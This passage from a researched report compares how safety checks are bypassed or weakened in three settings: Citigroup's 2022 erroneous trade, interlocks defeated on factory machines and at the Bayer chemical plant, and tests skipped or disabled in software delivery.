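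### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a trader in Citigroup's London office wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. A unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

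Two regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the order. The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

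At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. Reading them all would have required going through 40 screens. The trader could select "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

One of the soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total, and it might have revealed the mistake. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed was down, it showed only that the total could not be found. A last box then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

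The trader probably didn't read "$196 billion", as it's hard to believe that anyone could read that and carry on. In an incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had closed a pop-up from the same system and later explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss the warnings. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate.

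The hard blocks did better. The FCA's figures, which it rounded, show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival in the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had started | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

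The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken order by value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was more than 400 times what the trader had intended to sell.

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately, stopping any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Under the $2 billion limit, a basket of 349 stocks could total up to $698 billion, more than the mistaken order. Three days after the incident, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million, but a basket of this many stocks could still reach $87 billion.

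A limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had installed one in May 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that amount. The $58 million basket the trader intended was about a seventieth of the limit and would have passed. London added the same limit on 13 May, eleven days after the incident and nine years after New York.

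The FCA found that another hard block would also have stopped everything if it had applied to these orders. Citigroup rejected orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume when they went straight to an exchange, but not when they went through its trading algorithms, as these did.

The damage was limited because the trader had chosen an algorithm that splits an order into small pieces and sells them over the rest of the day. The trader noticed a strange position on a risk screen at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10, after several attempts. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

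Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, Citigroup sensibly raised the threshold from 5% to 15% to avoid false blocks. Nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years, and on the day of the incident the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later.

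The staff responsible for monitoring trades also missed the order. Those who normally monitored such trades were on leave, and the desk covering for them received 284 alerts in six seconds and did not escalate them. Its staff were busy calling other desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two fines, £27.8 million and £33.9 million according to the FCA, together exceeded the loss.

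Neither regulator blames speed for the missing limit. A computer can compare one total with $4 billion almost instantly, and so short a delay could not have mattered for an order that would take all day to fill. The single click saved the trader several minutes of reading, but neither regulator says the trader was in a hurry.

An earlier incident at Citigroup comes closer to a check being removed for speed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the business asked its technology team in January 2021 to switch off some checks in its order router because another system had already performed them. A software bug caused this to switch off the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price too. In May, a client's order set off a loop that sent about 600 orders a second, and the router had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem,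 but Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because the disabled checks sent no alerts.

The regulator does not give the reason for the request. This record suggests a performance motive, because removing duplicate work is a standard way to make a router faster, but the aim could equally have been to reduce false blocks or simplify maintenance.

### How the three failures compare

Knight's engineers moved the counter for another purpose without realising that the old code depended on it. Citigroup's technology team also lost three checks by accident, while switching off others. At Goldman, one employee made the decision to lift checks in the course of a morning. Citigroup's decision to widen its price threshold was deliberate and reasonable, but the wider threshold stayed in force because nobody was responsible for reversing it.

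Staff were also unclear more than once about who could change a limit. Goldman's employee thought he was allowed to lift the breakers. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in their price-quoting system about 985 times without the firm's required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most were probably harmless, but a firm that doesn't notice unapproved changes won't notice the ones that raise the limit.

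The mistakes also differed in how easily a computer could have recognised them. A Goldman order was visibly wrong on its own because its price was $1, and a tighter limit on each order would have caught thousands of them. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares, so each would have passed a check on order size. Only a running total could have shown that the router had kept trading after the customer's order was filled. In Citigroup's basket, some orders were big enough to stop individually, but many more were alarming only when added together.

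Knight and Citigroup's London desk both lacked an automatic limit on the total. So did Goldman, a year after Knight's loss. Goldman calculated how much of its capital it was using only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it went over its threshold. The SEC treated this as a separate violation that had not contributed to Goldman's accident.

Whether a block is hard or soft depends on who is trying to get past it. The program that sent Goldman's orders could not override the circuit breakers, but an employee could. It would not have been practical to make the breakers impossible to lift, since they also trip on harmless bursts of orders and somebody has to restart trading. Goldman could have required a second person to approve lifting them, or required the employee to find out what was causing the messages first.

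Citigroup's traders could not override its hard blocks, and those blocks worked, but the firm had set them too high. The order system warned about any single order over $50 million and refused only those over $2 billion. Between those limits, the only protection was a trader who read the warnings, and on 2 May the trader overrode them without scrolling through them. Cutting the hard limit to $250 million made that range much smaller without adding any warnings for traders to read.

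## Bypassed interlocks on factory machines and in chemical plants

In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a study for Germany's industrial accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues found that bypassing a safety device on a metalworking machine took about 12 minutes on average, compared with the single click Citigroup's trader needed to dismiss 646 soft warnings. Operators still thought it worth doing. The financial regulators rarely recorded why a check was missing, but the German researchers asked about motives directly, and the most common answer was that a bypass saves time.

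### How a guard interlock works

A computer-controlled lathe or milling machine cuts metal behind a sliding door. When the door closes, a metal tongue on it, called the actuator, enters a switch on the frame and the machine can run. Opening the door pulls the tongue out and stops the machine. Some doors also stay locked until the moving parts stop. WA FACE's *Safety Interlocks Bypassed on Feller Bunchers* (2019) describes a similar device on tree-cutting machines, whose hydraulics work only while the closed cab door presses a button or faces a magnetic sensor.

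The interlock switch reacts almost instantly, but the operator loses time stopping the machine, opening the door, looking at the part or clearing the metal chips, closing the door and starting again. False blocks caused about half the time the programming team lost to its check. They cause nearly all the time lost to an interlock, because most of the time an operator who reaches into a running machine is not hurt.

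People usually defeat an interlock by making the switch register a closed door when the door is open. Of 126 descriptions of bypassing that Apfeld and colleagues collected, 73% involved the door switch. Most often someone had taken the actuator off the door and left it in the switch, while others had bridged or removed the switch. About 9% had taken off a fixed guard, and only 3% had changed the machine's software. The materials are usually simple. WA FACE calls bypassing common practice on the logging machines and shows buttons held down with a cable tie. SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* describes an Australian case in which someone had bypassed the interlock with a home-made metal key, and a worker became trapped in the machine and broke several ribs.

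### Whether the 37% refers to machines or devices

The German study, by HVBG, then the federation of industrial accident insurers, is best known for the figure of 37%. According to HVBG's press release, now published by its successor DGUV, at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines are affected by bypassing, permanently or temporarily.

The questionnaire asked respondents to estimate what percentage of the protective devices on machines people had permanently defeated, and what percentage they defeated from time to time. The average answers, in the appendices published by DGUV, were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%. That is a percentage of devices, not machines, and a machine can have several devices. If every machine in a factory had three guarded doors, and people bypassed one door on each, the figure would be 33% of devices but 100% of machines. The words "at least" are also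 unjustified, since an average of guesses can be too high as easily as too low.

Later summaries report the result differently. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), three of the study's own researchers, correctly use devices as the unit in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*. A safety briefing by Larkin (2020), *Don't Override Safety Devices*, also refers to devices but presents the result as a finding that a third of them "were disabled", although nobody counted them. The researchers had considered a full survey but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies.

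The press release's "around 1,000 experts" were 940 people who filled in a two-page form, mostly at training courses. About 65% were insurers' inspectors or companies' own safety specialists, and the rest were course participants from factory floors or management. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for permanent bypasses and 20 points for temporary ones, roughly as large as the averages. The inspectors' answers add up to 38% and the company specialists' to 32%. Either group could be wrong, because inspectors see a factory only briefly and staff can undo most bypasses in minutes, while company specialists are being asked about machines they are supposed to keep safe. I take the result to mean that experienced people thought bypassing was very common, but I would not rely on the second digit of the percentages.

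There was nothing to check the estimate that bypassed devices cause a quarter of accidents on machines against, because the insurers' accident statistics had no code for a bypassed device. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) repeats the estimate and adds that these accidents occur "solely" because of the bypass, but the questionnaire had no question about that.

### Why operators bypass them

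The form also asked respondents to explain in their own words why people defeat safety devices. They gave 1,605 reasons:

| Reason | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time, working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or targets | 226 | 14% |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or device | 177 | 11% |
| Making particular operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
| Simplifying the work | 122 | 8% |
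| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Not knowing or thinking about the danger | 99 | 6% |
| Ignoring or underestimating the risk | 80 | 5% |
| Organisational obstacles and others | 39 | 2% |

Saving time, time pressure and raising production together make up 43% of the reasons given for bypassing interlocks. This is much better evidence of a performance motive than anything in the trading cases, but it comes mostly from safety staff explaining other people's behaviour.

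In a second part of the study, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed device on their rounds or someone in the company pointed one out. They collected 202 cases, which show what bypasses look like and what people gain from them. The cases can't show how common bypassing is, because every machine in the sample had a bypass.

About a quarter of those who answered named faster work or higher output as the benefit of bypassing. The other main benefit was a better view of the work, which one chapter of the study puts at roughly a quarter of answers and another at 12%. When respondents rated how much the device got in the way, on a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the restricted view highest, at 2.6, and the slower pace of work at 2.0. So experts cite speed most when they explain bypassing in general, but on particular machines visibility matters at least as much.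 Operators themselves answered the question about benefits in only 71 of the 202 cases. Inspectors or safety specialists answered most of the others, sometimes with an operator's help, so these answers are partly second-hand.

People may also cite poor visibility because it sounds more acceptable than their real reason for bypassing an interlock. The study's engineers doubted this complaint about machining centres, which drill and mill in one enclosure, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece even with the door open.

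Sixty-eight respondents estimated how much longer clearing faults would take without the bypass. The average was 59%, although the answers ranged from 0 to 600% and a few very large ones raised it. At that average, a fault that takes ten minutes to clear with the device bypassed would take about 16 with it working. A bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up would make up that time after about two faults. On a machine that jams every day, it would therefore start saving time within about two days, provided nobody gets hurt.

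Some operators had little choice but to bypass the interlock. Smoothing a part with abrasive on a lathe, for example, needs a higher speed than the machine's setting mode allows, so operators did it in automatic mode with the interlock bypassed. The study's engineers counted 100 machines with bypasses in automatic mode, and 60 of them had no safe way to do the manual work. The other 40 had one, but their operators still bypassed the interlock. The study's overview gives a lower share of machines without a safe way, 30 to 40%.

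A bypass made for one awkward task also tends to stay in place afterward. In 69% of cases, nobody reversed it when the machine went back to automatic production, though respondents thought 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo. The operator saves time during a ten-minute adjustment, then works the rest of the shift without protection, even though the bypass may then save little or no time.

Managers mostly knew about the bypasses. Companies tolerated them in 60% of cases and expected operators to use them in another 14%. Piece rates don't explain much of this, since the operator's pay depended on output in only 28% of cases. Most of the machines weren't old either, as 58% dated from 1995 or later. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown the customer how to bypass the interlock.

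Operators also saw much less danger in the bypass than inspectors and safety specialists did, rating it 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.2. The study's psychologists attributed this to experience, because after a thousand uneventful days people conclude that nothing ever happens. But 27 of the 202 machines had already had an accident and 13 a near miss, though the bypass was not necessarily the cause. In most workplaces near misses far outnumber accidents, so staff had probably forgotten or never reported many of them.

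### The insurers' newer survey

The insurers repeated the survey online between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) has answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals. This time the question was about machines, and respondents estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of them, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily.

The two estimates, 37% and 27%, are not good evidence that bypassing declined, because the first survey covered metalworking and the second covered all industries. In the wood and metal industries, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37% of devices, but it gives no sign of a large improvement in metalworking. However, 57% of the respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years. The insurers recruited respondents at trade fairs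 and through social media advertising, which probably attracted people already interested in the problem.

The tasks had hardly changed. Respondents most often named finding and clearing faults (63%), followed by setting up (52%) and repairs (51%). Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of the bypass.

Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere, and were twice as likely to report an accident caused by a bypass (37% against 18%). DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' "huge influence". Managers very likely do have influence, but part of the difference could come from how closely respondents look at machines. Each respondent answered all of these questions, and someone who looks closely will notice more bypasses, more accidents and more managers who know about them. Company size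 could also explain part of the difference, since respondents in firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37% of machines were affected, and managers there were more likely to know.

### British machine shops

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a smaller study of computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal under a computer program. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974) found that operators commonly defeated interlocks on "semi-CNC" machines, which are typically hand-operated with some computer control added. They did so when setting up the machine, running a new program for the first time to see whether it cut correctly, clearing chips and removing sharp edges from parts. Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded this as normal.

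The researchers interviewed people at a fairly small number of small and medium-sized firms, so the study can't show how common bypassing is in British engineering, and HSE warns against generalising from it. It is more useful for explaining why people bypass interlocks. Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* summarises the reasons from a guard manufacturer's point of view. Chips soon scratched the guard windows so badly that operators could not see through them. Some large parts did not fit behind the guard. Some operators said they got more done by clearing chips without stopping the machine, or by finishing one side of a part while the machine cut another. Many operators knew the dangers but trusted their experience to keep them safe.

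British court cases show why firms bypass interlocks and how long a bypass can last. SHP's *Safety guards were "deliberately defeated", court hears* (2015) reports that a firm was fined for defeating the interlocks on its machines for production reasons. An inspector found the problem in that case. In *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings*, the problem was discovered only after an accident. An experienced machinist was clearing chips with a stick when his hand slipped onto a rotating cutter, which almost severed his finger. The door switch had been out of action for at least two years.

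### Comparing the work with and without the guard

If operators bypass guards that get in their way, designers should be able to predict which ones they will bypass. Lüken and colleagues suggested a checklist for this, which engineers developed into an incentive assessment associated with ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards. According to Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass*, the 2013 edition of the standard requires machine builders to consider why someone might want to bypass an interlock.

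Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, explains a version of the method. The designer lists every task on the machine, including cleaning and fault-finding, and compares doing it with and without the guard. Eleven questions cover the possible gains from working without the guard: whether the work would be easier, faster or more precise; whether the operator could see or hear better, use less effort, walk less, move more freely or avoid interruptions; and whether the machine would handle more or material would flow better. Each answer gets a score, and Tomei recommends looking at the total as well, because several small annoyances can add up to a good reason to bypass the guard.

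Suppose a designer scores how much an operator would gain by bypassing the guard on a lathe during three tasks, giving each type of benefit 0 for no gain, 1 for some and 2 for a large one. Loading a new part scores 1, since the machine has to stand still anyway and the guard only adds opening a door. Watching the first cut of a new part scores 3, with two points for the view and one for precision. Clearing chips during a long cut scores 5, with two points for speed, two for avoiding an interruption and one for ease. The designer can expect operators to bypass the guard to clear chips, and since most bypasses stay in place, they will then be unprotected during the other two tasks as well. The remedy is to have the machine remove its own chips, and perhaps to add a replaceable window or a slow mode for running with the door open.

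The newer German survey offers some support for this reasoning. In it, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as interlocked doors. Only 15% said so of protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise don't interfere with the operator's work. Light barriers are also harder to trick than door switches, which may explain part of the gap. They can't replace every door, because doors also stop flying pieces of metal.

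Regulators often focus instead on making guards difficult to bypass. SafeWork SA's *Machine Guarding Factsheet 2026* (2026) tells employers to make bypassing as hard as possible. That helps against bypasses that take a few minutes, but some people in the German study had spent up to three hours on theirs. Three hours of work is unlikely to deter an operator who loses half an hour a day to a guard.

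A start-up test makes a door interlock more tedious to bypass. The machine won't start a shift until someone has opened and closed the door and the switch has registered both. An operator who has taped the actuator into the switch would have to remove it for every test and tape it back afterwards, according to an Engineering Update article promoting a switch manufacturer's products. The test cannot prevent a bypass later in the shift.

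The assessment depends on the designer knowing what operators really do. Companies consulted operators and maintenance staff about buying the machine in only 19% of the German cases.

### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

In a chemical plant, an interlock may check a temperature or a liquid level instead of a door, and bypassing it can endanger people who don't know about the bypass. On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report on the explosion in 2011.

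The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide that gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding any methomyl. In a hot vessel, methomyl breaks down about as fast as it arrives, so little of it is present at any time. If the vessel is cold, methomyl accumulates, and when the contents warm up, it all breaks down at once and releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

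Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough. During the start-up, operators bypassed them and fed in methomyl before properly filling and heating the vessel. Equipment upstream was malfunctioning, so the liquid contained far more methomyl than usual.

The Board traced the bypass to the vessel's heater, which could not produce the temperature the interlock required. Like the German machinists who had no safe way to do the job on their machines, the operators had to either defeat the interlock or leave the unit idle.

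Production pressure played a role earlier. The Board concluded that Bayer had started the unit too soon because it wanted to resume making methomyl and Larvin, a pesticide made from it. Staff had not finished checking the equipment, calibrating a new computer control system or carrying out the safety review that should precede a start-up. More time would have given someone a chance to notice that the interlock and the heater were incompatible, and to repair the heater instead of bypassing the interlock.

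### Bypasses with a time limit

A chemical plant can't ban bypasses altogether. Technicians have to test and repair sensors while the plant runs, and some interlocks would prevent a cold start. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, therefore allows bypasses under certain conditions.

The plant's engineers must plan for bypasses in advance, with written procedures for controlling and removing each one. They must set a maximum time the plant may run with the device bypassed. The standard does not prescribe a single time limit, since a safe limit depends on the hazard. A key or password must protect the bypass switch, and operators must know, through an alarm or a procedure, that the bypass is on. Most importantly, the plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures, such as an operator watching a second thermometer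 with a hand on the shut-off valve, reduce the risk enough in the meantime.

Some plants enforce the limit with a timer that sounds an alarm or ends the bypass, while in the German factories a bypass normally lasted until somebody removed it. A timer of this kind would also suit AI agents.

The time limit matters because even a short bypass can cancel most of the benefit of a reliable device. Engineers describe a safety function by the share of demands on which it fails, a demand being an occasion when it is needed. Suppose it fails on 1% of them. It then lets through one dangerous event in 100, which makes it a 100-fold risk reduction. While someone has it bypassed, it fails on every demand. If q is the failure rate in normal operation and b is the share of time in bypass, the overall failure rate is

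b + (1 − b)·q

If a safety function that normally fails on 1% of demands is bypassed 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, it fails on about 6% of demands overall (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595). The risk reduction falls from 100-fold to about 17-fold.

Buying better equipment hardly helps. A function that fails on only 0.1% of demands reduces risk 1,000-fold if it is never bypassed, but only about 20-fold with the same 18 days of bypass, because no device can do better than that if it is off for a twentieth of the time. To keep the original function's risk reduction above 90-fold, the plant would have to limit bypasses to about ten hours a year.

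This calculation assumes that demands are equally likely at any time, which is often too optimistic. Operators most want a bypass during start-up, which is also when temperatures, levels and flows are furthest from normal. If half of the demands came during the 5% of the time when the function is bypassed, it would fail on just over half of all demands and reduce risk only about 2-fold.

The substitute measures can recover much of the lost risk reduction. Suppose demands are again spread evenly and an operator at the valve catches nine out of ten dangerous events during the bypass. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 1.45%, and the risk reduction is about 69-fold. However, the operator needs a working thermometer and no more urgent tasks, which is hard to ensure during a rushed start-up.

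## Skipped, disabled and selected tests in software delivery

The German insurers had to estimate how often people bypassed interlocks because nobody kept a record. Software teams keep a history of their code, which includes every change that switches off a test. Researchers can therefore count these changes, see how long each test stayed off and often read the developer's reason. These reasons help researchers tell whether a test was switched off because it took too long or because it gave false alarms.

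### What happens when a developer submits a change

In continuous integration (CI), a server builds the software and runs its tests every time a developer submits a change. The developer saves the change as a commit, with a short message describing it, and usually opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the commit into the main version of the code. Many projects block the merge until the tests pass. The team later releases the main version to customers, so the tests run before the change reaches them.

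The delay is far longer than in the trading cases. In *HybridCISave*, a study of 100 projects, Jin and Servant (2023) found that runs took a median of about seven minutes. Failures are also common. In *Which Commits Can Be CI Skipped?*, Abdalkareem, Mujahid and colleagues (2018) found that about 8% of runs failed in the median Java project they examined.

Developers can skip a whole test run by adding a marker to the commit message. They can also disable a single test with a marker in the code, such as @Ignore in Java, so that the run can pass without it. Or they can ignore a failure, rerun the tests until they pass, or run only a chosen subset.

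Skipping a test run usually does less harm than disabling a test. Each run tests the whole program, so the next run also covers the change that went untested. Skipping a run therefore only delays testing, unless the team releases the software before the next run. A disabled test, however, stays off for every later change until somebody turns it back on.

### Most skipped runs would have found nothing

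Only 58 of the 392 projects that Abdalkareem and colleagues examined had ever skipped a run on purpose, and on average projects skipped runs for just 0.45% of their commits. The researchers read all 1,813 skipped commits and found eight reasons, plus a remainder:

| What the commit changed | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and other files without code | 943 | 52% |
| Version number, to prepare a release | 274 | 15% |
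| Comments in the code | 109 | 6% |
| Housekeeping files, such as lists of files to ignore | 68 | 4% |
| Layout of the code | 21 | 1% |
| Program code | 191 | 11% |
| Build settings | 112 | 6% |
| Tests | 18 | 1% |
| Other or unclear | 190 | 10% |

The first five kinds of change should not affect a test result. They account for up to 78% of the skips, though the exact share is uncertain because one commit can count in several rows. Changes to program code, build settings or tests make up about 18% and can break something. Some only renamed a variable or reworded a log message, but others moved code between classes, and the researchers thought the server should have tested those.

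The researchers judged the skips by the kind of change and did not go back and run the skipped tests, so "harmless" means a failure was unlikely.

They also surveyed 512 developers and received 40 replies. Of those who replied, 44% said they skip runs when the result would not change, 36% to save time and 28% to save computing resources. One didn't want to block the queue for colleagues. Few mentioned unreliable tests, so speed is the main motive here, but most people seem to act on it only when the run would be pointless. More worryingly, one developer skipped the run when something was broken and skipping would "(probably) fix things faster", even though an urgent repair is the kind of change that most needs a test.

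Most of the harmless skips follow simple rules, so a computer can make them. Abdalkareem and colleagues wrote a tool that recognises the first five kinds of change and estimated that it could skip 18% of runs on average. But the median project would have saved only about four hours of server time, over a period that was typically more than two years.

### Disabled tests tend to stay disabled

Kim, Yang and colleagues (*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, 2021) searched about 122,000 commits made between 2015 and 2020 in 15 large open-source Java systems. They found 949 commits, about 0.8% of the total, that disabled tests. These commits contained 3,111 changes that each disabled a test or an entire test class, an average of about three per commit.

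Of the 3,017 disabled tests in the study, 918 were on again at the end of the period, 1,251 were still off, and developers had deleted the other 848. About 70% had therefore not returned. The study is often summed up by its finding that 41% never came back, but that figure leaves out the deleted tests. Some tests had been disabled too recently for anyone to have repaired them, but this can't explain most of the cases. Tests that returned had been off for a median of 39 days, while those still off had been off for a median of more than two years.

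The researchers then took a sample of 349 disabled tests and looked for reasons in the code, the commit messages and the bug reports. Their table of reasons covers 327 cases, which I have grouped as follows:

| Why developers disabled the test | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It failed because of a bug they were still fixing | 81 | 25% |
| They were adding or improving a feature | 62 | 19% |
| It was flaky, failing only some of the time | 42 | 13% |
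| No reason found | 32 | 10% |
| Somebody had to set it up by hand | 24 | 7% |
| Problems with software from outside the project | 21 | 6% |
| It was slow or expensive to run | 15 | 5% |
| Other reasons | 50 | 15% |

Slow or expensive tests account for only 15 cases, and flaky ones for nearly three times as many. In the largest group, the test had correctly detected a bug, and developers disabled the test while they worked on the fix. One failing test can hold up everybody's changes, so they may have done this to maintain throughput. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers disable tests to meet deadlines, but their categories don't record whether a deadline was near.

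Disabling a test during a repair is reasonable if someone turns it back on afterwards, but often nobody did. In the sample, 141 tests were still off, and for 68% of those, the problem that had led developers to disable them was already fixed. German factories left a similar share of bypasses (69%) in place after the awkward task was over, although a software developer can re-enable a test by deleting one line. Developers had re-enabled only 7 of the 42 flaky tests and 7 of the 32 tests they had disabled without explanation.

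A disabled test is easy to forget because the marker that disables it has no end date, the test run still passes, and the developer who added the marker may have left the project. In some cases, Kim and colleagues found no mention of the disabled test in the bug tracker.

Deferring time-consuming tests can fail in the same way. In Flink, a system for processing streams of data, developers took a speed test out of the automatic run and left a note to run it by hand before each release. This saves time on every change and may lose very little protection, but only if people remember to run the test. The researchers could not tell whether anyone did.

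### Flaky tests cost time as well as trust

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. For example, a test that clicks a button on a web page may fail only when the server is slow and the page hasn't finished loading. Eck, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Flaky Tests*, reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was finding 100 to 150 new flaky tests a week. Of the 121 developers they surveyed, 79% called flaky tests a moderate to serious problem.

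Even a low rate of false alarms matters when a project has many tests. If a project has 1,000 tests and each fails wrongly once in 2,000 runs, the chance that at least one of them fails wrongly in a given run is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 39%. The server would therefore reject about two in five correct changes.

Developers most often respond to a flaky test by running it again. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) asked developers how often they take various actions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (often). Rerunning scored 2.67 and attempting a repair 2.41. Documenting the problem for later scored 1.62 and doing nothing 1.19, while deleting the test and marking it to be skipped each scored just over 0.9. Disabling was also far from the usual response in Mozilla's records. Among 200 flaky tests that its developers had dealt with,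 they disabled about 1% of those with timing problems and 16% of those that accepted too narrow a range of results.

Rerunning a failed test is sensible when the failure is a false alarm. In the invented project, if the server repeats a failed test up to twice and accepts any pass, false alarms practically disappear, provided the failures are independent. But some real bugs are also intermittent. If a bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs, a single run blocks it 30% of the time. With two reruns allowed, the bug is blocked only if the test fails three times in a row, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The reruns remove more than 90% of the protection against this bug, even though nobody has disabled a test.

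Parry and colleagues cite an analysis of logs from the CI service Travis CI, in which 47% of the failed builds that developers restarted by hand then passed. Developers presumably restarted the failures they already distrusted, so false alarms probably make up less than 47% of all failures. Even a build that passed on the second attempt may have failed the first time because of a real but intermittent fault in the program.

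People who saw flaky tests at least monthly agreed more strongly than those who saw them less often that such tests made them likelier to ignore potentially genuine failures (2.32 against 1.96 on the same kind of scale). They also reported taking no action more often and attempting repairs less often. A survey advertised on social media is weak evidence, but the results are consistent with what happened at Citigroup, where traders had learned to expect a pop-up full of unimportant warnings.

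Developers weaken flaky tests mainly because the tests are unreliable, but that unreliability also causes delay. Each rerun takes several more minutes, so a developer who complains about slow tests may have a reliability problem.

### Which tests can wait until after the merge

For *"Good" and "Bad" Failures in Industrial CI/CD*, Sun, Friberg and Staron (2025) discussed these choices with eight practitioners at four companies that make embedded software, which is built into machines and vehicles. The practitioners preferred early failures, because a problem found before the merge mostly affects the developer who caused it. After the merge, the same problem can stop everyone from merging and takes longer to trace.

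The participants were therefore wary of skipping tests before the merge to save time, unless the tool that chose the tests could explain its choice. Some companies had found it efficient to postpone jobs that rarely fail, but did so cautiously. Others ran long jobs in the evening or at weekends. The motives for all of these measures were speed and computing costs. Two participants also named flaky tests as a major cause of failed jobs. Eight people are too few to show how common such caution is, and companies that agree to discuss their testing with researchers may be unusually careful.

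Caching can make a run faster without dropping any test. The server keeps files that rarely change, such as outside software libraries, so it doesn't have to fetch them again for every run. *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (Ghaleb, da Costa and Zou, 2026) found that only 30% of 1,279 projects used it. Many developers didn't know about it. When the researchers offered 85 projects a change that turned caching on, 41 accepted. The build records end in 2016, so the adoption rate may be quite different today.

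Caching is a partial solution. It substantially shortened runs in only about a third of projects, and a third had out-of-date files in their caches.

### Predicting which tests will fail

Test selection is more systematic than random sampling, but it is useful only if the tests it skips are much less likely to fail than the ones it runs. The simplest rule is to skip tests that don't use any of the changed code. In Jin and Servant's data, when no test used the changed code, more than 90% of runs passed.

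Machine learning can also be used to choose which tests to run. Machalica and colleagues introduced one such method at Facebook in 2018, and later work such as *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) uses it as a point of comparison. Methods of this kind train a model on the project's history. Each training example pairs an earlier change with one test and records whether the test failed. The model learns which features are associated with failure, such as whether the test failed recently or how close its file is to the changed files in the project's folders. For a new change, the model estimates each test's chance of failing, and the server runs the tests above some threshold. A lower threshold means more tests and fewer missed failures.

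Jin and Servant's system combines several such methods. It skips a whole run if it predicts that the run will pass. Otherwise it starts the run but leaves out individual tests that several methods agree will pass. In its safest setting it saved 14% of the time spent on runs, or about a minute of a typical seven-minute run, and still carried out every failing run in the median project. Since this result is a median, the system may have missed failures in up to half of the projects.

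The prediction took about a hundredth of a second, so the main drawback of selection is the failures it misses. A later run of all the tests finds these before release and shows how many there were. It also keeps the training data sound. If the server ran only the tests that the model chose, it would have no record of failures in the others, and the model would keep skipping those tests.

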